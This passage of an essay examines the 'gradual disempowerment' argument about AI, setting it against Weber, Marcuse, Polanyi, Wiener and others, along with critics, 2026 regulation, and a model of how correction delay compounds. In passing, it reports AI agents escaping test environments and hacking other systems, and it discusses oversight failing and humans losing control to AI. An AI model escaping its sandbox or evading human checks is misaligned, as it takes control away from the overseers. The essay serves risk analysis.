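Weber therefore deserves credit for the idea that people can lose every institution they might appeal to. But in his account this happens because a government deliberately merges institutions, and a country can avoid it by keeping them apart. In the AI argument, institutions can remain separate and even hostile to each other. A regulator might keep fighting a company over money or territory while neither has any reason to care what happens to the public. The private worker Weber described could get help from the state, presumably partly because the state wanted his taxes, vote and military service.

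Weber's remedy also depends on people. He wanted a powerful parliament whose leaders had won their positions in open political struggle and could therefore control the officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect such leaders to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass. Weber anticipated their argument, in Merton's sense of the term, because he described much the same result but gave it a different cause.

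Herbert Marcuse came even closer on how widely the problem could spread. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he wrote that technology was merging culture, politics and the economy into a single system that "swallows up or repulses all alternatives". Kulveit and colleagues chose the same three areas. Marcuse thought a country could have rival parties, many newspapers and "countervailing powers" and still have no effective opposition, because they would argue only about how to run the existing system. Ellul, who thought nobody could keep the good techniques and refuse the bad, had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier.

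Marcuse's explanation was that rising living standards gave both workers and owners, who had once been enemies, a reason to preserve the system. The system also led people to want what it could supply. This is a good description of relative disempowerment. The main difference is that the people Marcuse described could still stop the system, though most no longer wanted to, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people may want to stop it and be unable to.

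Marcuse did not think the outside had completely disappeared. He said his book would waver between the hypothesis that advanced industrial society could prevent fundamental change for the foreseeable future and the hypothesis that forces existed which might break through. He thought the first tendency was dominant. In the book's last pages, which *Marcuse and Marginality* quotes, he looked for opposition among "outcasts and outsiders", including the unemployed and the unemployable. Marcuse (1967) still thought opposition was concentrated among outsiders.

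AI could put most of the population in that position. By Marcuse's theory, this should create a far larger opposition, because many more people would urgently need change. But that opposition might also be much weaker, because its members would have no work to withhold. Marcuse said less about how outsiders could win than about why they would want to resist.

### Polanyi's double movement

Karl Polanyi is a better source for the critics than for Kulveit and colleagues. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he described the history of market society as a double movement. Reformers tried to let markets govern everything, including land, labour and money, while other people tried to protect society from the results by passing labour laws, imposing tariffs and forming unions. Polanyi therefore expected markets to provoke opposition from outside, and did not describe a society that had lost the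 ability to produce it.

Polanyi argued that markets could not simply be left to run because land, labour and money are "fictitious commodities", which nobody produces in order to sell. Labour is people's activity, so an employer who uses it up like coal also uses up the people. AI labour, by contrast, is a real commodity in Polanyi's sense, because companies produce it for sale. A firm can run it all night and then delete it without exhausting anybody.

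This removes one of the pressures behind the double movement, though not all of them. People who had lost their jobs would still want protection and could demand it through elections. But many of the workers who won protection in the past could withhold their labor. Polanyi's history can't show whether a countermovement would succeed without that advantage. It also gives little reason to assume that one would turn out well, since he regarded fascism as one of the responses to the breakdown of market society.

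### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička developed the sociological objection most fully in August 2026. He distinguishes positive feedback, which strengthens the change that caused it, from negative feedback, which counteracts that change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and that Atoosa Kasirzadeh does the same in a scenario where many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He thinks both accounts show people sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition.

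According to Jedlička, the scenarios leave out how people interpret what is happening to them. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people may react to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. A company might blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management, and the workers could still turn against AI.

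Beliefs can then lead to organised action. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. The radicals could include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

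Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others may resist AI because they feel it is restricting their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

Countries may also follow different paths. Jedlička thinks early decisions about AI could have lasting effects, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did when it settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks, a choice that was very hard to reverse. He expects Europe's labour protections, China's party control and America's lighter regulation to produce different results, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. They could answer that countries that adopt AI slowly may lose power to those that adopt it faster.

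Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". A "technological singularity" is a threshold beyond which AI transforms the world, and Jedlička argues that expecting one could transform society first. People might become so afraid of advanced AI, or so determined to have it, that they changed how companies developed it or stopped them altogether. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because people acted on it.

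Jedlička exaggerates when he says the scenarios contain no negative feedback. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest and revolution, but argue that AI surveillance and policing could suppress them, as he acknowledges. The better reply is that resistance needs some way to work. Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a 148-day strike because the studios still needed them. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites had little lasting effect and that a government can emerge stronger from a revolt it has crushed. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of trusting that societies will correct themselves because the ones we know best did.

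But this reply only addresses resistance that comes too late. A social singularity would come early, while firms still needed staff and governments still needed taxpayers. People afraid of losing their bottlenecks could use them before they disappeared. This is the hardest part of Jedlička's case to answer. Kulveit and colleagues can say that growth and rising incomes may hide the loss, or that firms will spend money to oppose restrictions, but neither makes early resistance impossible. Jedlička's loyalists do, however, give us reason to expect strong opposition to that resistance.

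*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that handing work to AI is not permanent in itself. To judge whether it is too late, the paper suggests checking whether people still have practical ways to contest or replace the systems.

### Whether the people in charge could stop it

Davidson accepts more of the argument than Jedlička does. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that competition could take power away from most people even if no AI sought it and nobody planned a coup, but he expects a few owners, executives and officials to keep control. If developers can make AI do what people want, he thinks all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

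Davidson thinks cooperation would be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people control them. In his view, these people could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose everything through their rivalry. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate.

Kulveit answered that people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king can't decide how to spend the money, whereas medieval kings could decide how to spend much of it. A reader objected that the monarchy had not lost its power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown, and thought this looked more like an AI takeover. Weber's account of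 Germany supports Kulveit, because officials there took power without killing the monarch. Weber wrote that they let the monarch believe he was governing personally while they exercised power under his cover.

Another co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly give up control. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and anyone who refused could fall behind those who accepted.

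Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined rival countries so hostile that they rejected mutually beneficial agreements. Their AI systems couldn't verify each other's promises either, because an inspection would reveal too many secrets. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Even if he is right, most people would take little comfort in knowing that a few dozen others could still stop the process.

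### Public and legal pressure in 2026

Some of the reaction that Jedlička expected had begun by the end of 2026. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Opinion varies between regions, as Jedlička would predict. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

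Concern about AI has not yet led to a federal law in the United States. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It was still a discussion draft, with a single Republican backer.

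Regulators have gone further with powers they already had. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that the company said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

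The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August, as The Next Web reported, it has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law exempts such tests as research.

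OpenAI also stopped some of its own work. It announced a two-week pause of some training in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in safety tests. The pauses show that a leading company can stop, at least briefly, despite competition. But OpenAI made these decisions itself and could reverse them, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even if public concern influenced OpenAI, no outside institution made it stop.

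These events look more like attempts at a double movement than a working one, and an investigation shouldn't be counted as a success too soon. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that institutions often respond to complaints about their AI by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible. They also defend the system as accurate and efficient, and may use its complexity to resist outside audits, so the people who complain have to keep up the pressure long after their first victory.

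Most of the pressure also targets problems other than gradual disempowerment. The American and European inquiries concern deception, safety incidents and escaped agents. Neither would have much to investigate if a company replaced its entire staff with honest, reliable AI, yet gradual disempowerment could happen this way. The proposed limits on the growth of AI capabilities are more relevant, as is the writers' agreement, which protects people's place in the work.

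The institutions meant to restrain AI companies also show signs of facing the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the provision on state laws, according to The Next Web. In November, President Donald Trump said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. An AI company had tried to shape the law that would govern it, and competition between countries had limited what the government would do, although public criticism still had some effect.

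In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI after the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing down. The subscribers alleged an illegal agreement between competitors. Antitrust law is meant to protect the public from powerful companies, but here it could weaken another check by discouraging those companies from agreeing to be careful.

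Voters, courts and regulators can still act against AI companies, and most governments still depend on human workers and taxpayers. The lack of enforced rules so far doesn't prove that the countermovement has failed. Parliament did not appoint factory inspectors until 1833, 62 years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, though the mills still needed workers at that point.

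## Whether speed makes AI different

Factory inspectors arrived 62 years after Arkwright's mill and could still do some good, because factories had spread slowly and could not run without workers. Many people who write about AI doubt that anyone will have that long to respond. They make three separate claims: that AI acts faster than people can check it, that it improves faster than institutions adapt, and that it changes culture faster than people learn to resist harmful ideas.

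### Who makes the claims

Kulveit and colleagues make all three. They doubt that close supervision of AI workers would keep people in charge, because the work would be too fast and complex to follow. Reading every message from OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes run, at ten seconds each, would take one person about ten months without sleep. Rapid targeting in war raises the same worry, since nobody can undo a missile strike.

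Their claim about institutions is that an employer who hires a person has to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions and meet safety standards, but an employer who uses AI faces few comparable rules. Until regulators catch up, firms have an extra reason to replace people.

Most others who say that institutions are too slow are worried about a different danger, losing control of very capable AI. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In their statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

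Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Pachocki worried about slow safety research as much as slow government.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, describes how progress could get much faster. AI systems might find better training methods and designs that get more out of existing chips, and the improved systems could then find still better ones, all without waiting for new chip factories. Progress would keep accelerating only if the AI systems doing most of the research improved faster than new discoveries became harder to make.

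The claim about culture comes mainly from Kulveit and colleagues. They say people took years to develop cultural "antibodies", or learned wariness, against spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI could produce convincing fake videos, cleverer propaganda and very attractive artificial partners before people learned to handle them. It could also test many versions of a message and keep whichever spread best, as companies already do with advertisements. This would be dangerous even if people still did all the choosing, so the worry differs from Blackmore's about temes, which spread without people.

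### What a delay costs

A simple model shows why the delay might matter so much. Suppose a problem doubles in size every d months, and people need L months to notice it, agree on a response and enforce it. By then the problem has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Time for the problem to double | Growth if correction takes 60 months | Growth if correction takes 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
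| 12 months | 32-fold | about 6-fold |
| 6 months | about 1,000-fold | 32-fold |

How much a problem grows before it is corrected depends only on the ratio of the correction time to the problem's doubling time. If regulators become twice as fast but the problem also doubles twice as often, it grows by the same factor. Starting early helps far more when growth is fast. If correction takes five years and the problem doubles every six months, starting two years sooner reduces the growth from about 1,000-fold to 64-fold. If the problem doubles every five years, the same head start reduces it only from 2-fold to about 1.5-fold.

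The model lets a problem grow without limit, which real problems can't do. A practice that affects 5% of workers can grow only 20-fold before it affects everybody. It would reach everybody in about 52 months if it doubled every year, and in about 26 if it doubled every six months. A correction that took 60 months would come too late in both cases, and people would have lived with the full problem for about 8 months in the slower case and 34 in the faster one. That difference is real, but much smaller than the difference between 32 and 1,000.

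The model also treats the delay as fixed, although people often respond faster to a sudden shock. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, and trading software made the fall worse. An automatic five-second pause on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall. About five weeks later, regulators approved automatic halts for individual shares. Nobody could have checked those trades as they happened, but the exchange's system could pause trading under rules that people had written in advance.

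That crash was obvious and cost investors money. Gradual disempowerment might not cause alarm, because Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth and apparent prosperity to hide it.

The EU's AI Act is a better guide to how long a government takes to act when there has been no crash. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, from 2 August 2026, a little over 63 months later. A problem that doubled every year would have grown about 39-fold in that time.

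Counting from the proposal may be unfair, because the original text had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, and lawmakers settled most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Enforcement came 44 months after ChatGPT's release, long enough for about 13-fold growth. But companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The power to enforce a rule is also only the start of a correction, and nothing in the Act is designed to preserve people's economic or political leverage.

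### Older warnings about speed

Norbert Wiener made the claim about checking in 1960, in the *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He wrote that people might understand what a machine was doing, but only long after it had finished. They could criticise it in principle, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop the car. If nobody could interfere with a machine after it started, he argued, people should be very sure of its purpose beforehand.

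Wiener had already described the cause, the consequence and a remedy, so anyone who presents the claim about checking as new has rediscovered it in Merton's strict sense. Lack of credit is less of a problem here, because Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, quotes Wiener's article in *Human Compatible* (2019).

The French theorist Paul Virilio applied a similar idea to politics in *Speed and Politics* (1977), arguing that faster missiles left leaders so little warning that the decision to go to war would pass to automatic systems. Unlike Wiener's example of the driver, his argument anticipates that speed gives people a reason to hand over control in the first place. A government that expects its rival to respond in seconds cannot wait for a cabinet meeting. The competition between firms that Kulveit and colleagues describe has the same effect.

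The claim about institutions is older still. In *Social Change* (1922), William Ogburn, the sociologist who helped list simultaneous discoveries that same year, argued that tools and machines usually change first and that laws, customs and beliefs catch up later. He called the gap "cultural lag". For example, machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but states did not start passing effective compensation laws until about 1910. Ogburn also thought inventions would come faster and faster, because each one gives inventors more to combine.

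Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which assesses an earlier model, lists "Rapid Progress Outpacing Institutional Adaptation" among several threats it calls "abstract, uncertain, and novel". The possibility that AI will speed up its own development may fit that description, but the rest of the threat is Ogburn's cultural lag. The forty-year delay Ogburn described was about eight times as long as the delay before the AI Act became enforceable. Institutions may therefore have become faster too, although one comparison can't establish a trend.

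David Collingridge explained why a delay can be harmful even if a technology spreads slowly. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it and changing it is expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies that stay easy to change.

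His dilemma applies however quickly AI is adopted. A firm that has stopped training accountants can't quickly go back to human accountants, whether it took three years or thirty to reach that point. Faster adoption makes the dilemma worse by shortening the period in which people know about a harm and can still easily reverse it.

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman pointed out that constitutions are designed for legislatures to deliberate slowly and executives to act quickly. If events speed up, laws go out of date sooner, and power moves from parliaments to presidents and agencies. The United States in 2026 fits this fairly well, since a federal agency was investigating AI companies under its existing powers while Congress had only proposals. But Congress has been slow on many subjects, and the EU's legislature did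 pass an AI law.

Scheuerman added that letting the executive act alone can shorten the delay, but it also gives voters and their representatives less say over the response. The simple model does not include this consequence.

The closest precedent for the claim about culture is *Social Acceleration* by the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, published in German in 2005 and in English in 2013. Rosa distinguished faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, and argued that each drives the next. People who feel short of time want faster technology, which starts the cycle again. He thought basic arrangements of work and family once changed over several generations, then from one generation to the next, and now change within one lifetime.

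Rosa called the result a "contraction of the present", a phrase he took from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. It means that past experience stays a reliable guide for less time. A parent can teach a child to distrust strangers at the door and the lesson stays useful for decades, but advice about spotting fake photographs may be useless before the child is old enough to need it. Rosa therefore anticipated the idea behind cultural antibodies, but he did not have in mind the cause that AI adds, which is machines that could search for whatever people have not yet learned to resist.

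### The case that AI will spread slowly

The best objection to the claim about institutions is that it relies on the wrong measure of speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners could buy electric motors before 1900, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

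Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work in Jotwell gives a legal example: building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers is diffusion, which the review describes as still distant. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion further, into early adoption and the longer process in which people adapt their habits. He also stresses that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

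In the simple model, a regulator needs to know how quickly the use of AI doubles. Use may take years to double even if AI's abilities double in months. Current evidence supports this distinction between use and ability. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate doubled four times in about 13 months. The employment studies from the United States, France and Canada found nothing comparable over the same period.

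The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published a more recent statement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025. Interest in their earlier essay had surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, and they told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood the essay. They argued that one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is going. They can consistently say the same about the much better models of 2026, but rapid adoption would be harder for them to explain.

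Google offers some evidence that a company can adopt AI quickly. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the share of Google's code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. Google builds the tools, pays for its own computing power and employs people who like new software, so a hospital or a tax office will probably take much longer. But the example shows that adopting AI does not always take decades. A factory owner had to tear out the drive shafts, whereas a company can install a better model without rebuilding anything.

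Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, think claims of unprecedented speed ignore history. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the "Singularity" as a moment when AI would transform human life. Farrell and Shalizi say it began two hundred years ago, and that AI is another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". Steam and electricity changed production, and people also built large bureaucracies, national markets and mass democracies, which let millions of strangers coordinate. On this view, the same upheavals produced these institutions, rather than just leaving them behind.

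This usefully corrects the simple model, in which institutions only react, and weakens the claim that rapid change by itself makes AI unusual. But the new institutions took generations to build, and Farrell and Shalizi don't show that people could build their successors in a few years. They also wrote that developers update the largest language models only at long intervals because training them is so expensive, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, although these may share much of their training.

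### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI shortened its own doubling time, past rates of progress would be a poor guide. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to The News International, about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

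AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. If writing code takes a fifth of a research project's time, an AI that does it instantly makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. The researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

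A few weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he was speaking to the Financial Times and did not say that the process runs on its own.

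The report and the interview are compatible. AI might contribute a lot to each new model while progress stays at the same rate, because improvements are getting harder to find. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them, and a chief executive has commercial reasons to sound optimistic. The October report is the better evidence, since it was designed to measure the effect.

But progress can be steady and still fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an "extraordinary pace of development", with systems matching or beating human experts in more and more fields. The argument about delay does not require AI to accelerate, because a problem that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years.

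### Speed and the loss of leverage

Speed is therefore a difference of degree, and earlier writers had already described most of its effects. It becomes far more serious when human bottlenecks are also lost, because a correction may then no longer work by the time it arrives, which breaks an assumption of the simple model.

In the invented country described earlier, output would fall by 60% if everyone refused to cooperate, and the government gives way only if a refusal would cut output by at least 15%. Suppose people need five years to organise. If the country's dependence on them halves every five years, a full refusal would cut output by 30% by the time they are ready, so they can still win if half the population takes part. If dependence halves every year, that figure falls to 15% after two years and below 2% after five, so even a unanimous refusal would no longer make the government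 give way.

Now suppose dependence falls quickly but stops at 20%, because machines can't do the rest of the work. Three quarters of the population would have to refuse, but they could still win whether they did so after five years or fifty. Speed would have weakened their position sooner, but not permanently. And if dependence can fall to nothing, a slow decline only gives people more time to respond, which they might not use. So the argument for novelty depends on whether AI can remove the bottlenecks, and speed mostly determines whether anyone can respond before it does.

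This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption is only partly reassuring. Slow adoption would be a large benefit, because it would give governments time to learn and workers time to use the leverage they have. But it gives no reason to expect that firms or states will still need people once AI has been widely adopted.

Virilio's point about delegation makes the problem harder. A government that fell behind could use AI to draft rules, inspect companies and decide cases as quickly as the companies changed. This might cut the delay from years to days, but AI would also take over the work of the officials and legislators whose judgement the government used to need.

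## Whether the practical conclusions differ, and whether that excuses reinvention

AI safety researchers could concede that Ellul, Arendt and Blackmore described much of the danger first, and still ask why that matters. If people reach an old diagnosis independently and then recommend something new, they may have done no harm. Their agreement with the earlier writers might even be a reason to believe the diagnosis.

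Nobody in this debate seems to have argued at length that reinvention is excusable, so any full version of the argument is a reconstruction. Duvenaud came closest when he told Wiblin that he hoped to do such an "amateur job" of analysing gradual disempowerment that sociologists, historians and economists would feel baited into doing it better. His remark excuses naivety more than reinvention, but the reasoning is similar, because a crude version of an idea can be useful if it gets better-informed people to work on it. Duvenaud also complained that most experts won't consider machines that can compete with people at everything.

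The history of scurvy shows how the defence could be right. The English sea captain James Lancaster gave his crew lemon juice in 1601. The naval surgeon James Lind tested oranges and lemons against other treatments in 1747, and the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its fleets in 1795. Lind wasn't the first to recommend citrus fruit, but this did sailors no harm.

Independent agreement can also be evidence. Suppose a thinker has a 60% chance of concluding that technology is escaping human control if it really is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Starting from even odds, one thinker reaching that conclusion raises the probability to 67%, and a second who reaches it independently raises it to 80%. If the second grew up on the same stories and fears as the first, their agreement adds much less. AI researchers have surely met plenty of fiction about runaway machines, so they aren't independent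 of Ellul's tradition just because they don't cite him. They also have some evidence of their own, because they know from training AI systems how easily a system can score well on a target without doing what its designers wanted.

### What people miss when they start again

The history of scurvy also shows that people who don't know from earlier work why a remedy worked or failed can easily repeat the failure. In the 1860s the navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions.

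Researchers can miss arguments in the same way. Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, a charge that scholars have argued over for decades. He distinguishes a strong version, in which technology develops by its own logic and determines social change, from a weaker one, in which society has some influence but technology is still the main cause. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's view that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

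Kulveit and colleagues knew at least some of this debate, because they cite one of the best contributions to it, Allan Dafoe's 2015 article "On Technological Determinism". Jedlička cites it too, for his definition. Dafoe observed that scholars mostly use "determinism" to dismiss claims they dislike, and argued that both sides can be right at different scales. Historians who study one workshop or one town find people choosing between designs for many reasons. The choices look much less free across many countries and several generations, because those who turn down a useful technology fall behind in economic and military competition.

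Japan is a good example, although historians dispute the details. Its rulers restricted guns in the seventeenth century, and the country's firearms changed little for about two hundred years while it was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had to modernise its weapons quickly. Roland could say that the Japanese had chosen not to pursue a technology available to them, and Dafoe could answer that they had that choice only until a competitor arrived.

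The dispute affects which remedies would work. If Dafoe is right, persuading one firm or country to keep people in charge will do little unless something also weakens the competition. Kulveit and colleagues could have used this point to answer Jedlička in advance and to rank their own proposals. Kulveit is not a determinist. He wrote in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that an "intentional civilization" could steer which technologies it develops, but in practice he expects a race between people who build AI that strengthens human influence and people who try to make human labour worthless as fast as possible.

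A proposal to tax AI shows more clearly what can go wrong. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI models, measured in tokens, partly as a defence against gradual disempowerment. It compares a state funded by AI to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and asserts that most people in such oil states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman. Eibl and Hertog argue that the sultan there shared the oil money because he feared a revolt.

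The mistake affects the remedy, because what a government does with its revenue depends on who can threaten it, and the token tax doesn't change who can. The paper also argues that states will lose their incentive to look after citizens once most of their revenue comes from taxing AI, and a token tax would make that happen sooner. It proposes passing the tax early, while governments still care about their citizens. But a later government that no longer cared could keep collecting the tax and stop sharing the proceeds.

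### What Kulveit and colleagues recommend

Kulveit and colleagues make four kinds of proposal:

- **Measurement.** Researchers would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture comes from AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.
- **Limits on AI.** Governments would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their work in important sectors.
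- **Stronger human influence.** People would get faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output they can understand, and AI delegates that argue for their interests at machine speed.
- **"Ecosystem alignment".** Researchers would work out how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests, as alignment researchers try to do for a single AI.

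Kulveit and colleagues warn that limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, so stricter limits give firms and governments more reason to evade them. For example, a company might keep a human manager who approves whatever the AI decides.

It is hard to measure how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose a law firm earns 100, pays 60 to lawyers and 10 to an AI supplier, and keeps 30 as profit. It then dismisses half its lawyers and uses twice as much AI, while competition between suppliers halves the price. The lawyers now get 30, the supplier still gets 10, and the firm keeps 60. AI does twice as much work, but its share of the firm's income is unchanged. A statistician who tracked only AI's share of GDP could therefore miss the change, and would need to count decisions and jobs as well.

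One of the paper's co-authors, who runs the forecasting company Metaculus, is trying to combine such measures in a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The project was still at an early stage in August 2025, when Duvenaud told Wiblin that the basic difficulty is defining what a group of people wants and what would have happened if they had wanted something else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests following the same armed forces over many years and using forecasting methods to detect a loss of control before the worst effects arrive. An index would need a clear definition of gradual disempowerment, and the 2026 paper says that nobody yet has a formal framework that provides one, even for military AI.

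Duvenaud is also working on a more unusual tool with several others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models. They want to train a language model only on text written before 1930, have it predict headlines from 1940, and adjust their method until the predictions improve. They could then apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask it about 2035. Although the tool is new, Winner was already describing reformers in 1977 who hoped that some new science of the future would let society foresee what its technology would do.

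Others would put the remedies in a different order. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture comes first, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. On this view, a bad culture produces bad politics, which produces weak regulation and still faster adoption of AI. If so, a tax or an oversight law would address a late effect of the problem. But the paper overstates its evidence. It says recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, citing a 2014 work. In a later experiment, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant effect on polarisation.

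### What older writers recommended

Several older writers proposed remedies detailed enough to compare with these. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would lower wages and leave a few immensely rich owners, with much of the population working as their butlers and kitchen maids. He called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". Meade thought that taxing the rich to top up everyone else's income would help, but that it would weaken incentives and leave property concentrated. He also wanted public ownership of some capital and a "property-owning democracy", in which inheritance taxes and help for small savers would spread ownership widely. He valued property for the security and bargaining strength it gives its owner, as well as for the income.

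Davidson's plan to give everyone shares in AI companies is very close to Meade's, and Sweden has tried something similar. In 1976 the union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds run by employees. If a company's annual profit is 10% of its value, it issues shares worth 2% of its value each year, and the funds own about half of it after 35 years. Business owners fought the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version, which a new government abolished after the 1991 election. Swedish workers had some of the strongest unions in the world, and employers needed their labor. A plan to spread ownership of AI would face similar opposition, possibly without either advantage, so anyone who proposes one should study what happened to Meidner's.

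Hilaire Belloc, an Anglo-French writer, attacked state provision in *The Servile State* (1912). He thought capitalism was unstable because most citizens were politically free but owned nothing. Reformers were offering these citizens security, for example through Britain's compulsory insurance scheme of 1911, and Belloc expected the citizens to lose their freedom in exchange. He thought the law would eventually guarantee the propertyless a living and compel them to work for the owners. He wanted to spread land and tools among ordinary families instead. His argument is a good precedent for the warning that people can come to depend on the state that rescues them, but the dependants he describes are valuable workers whom the owners want to keep.

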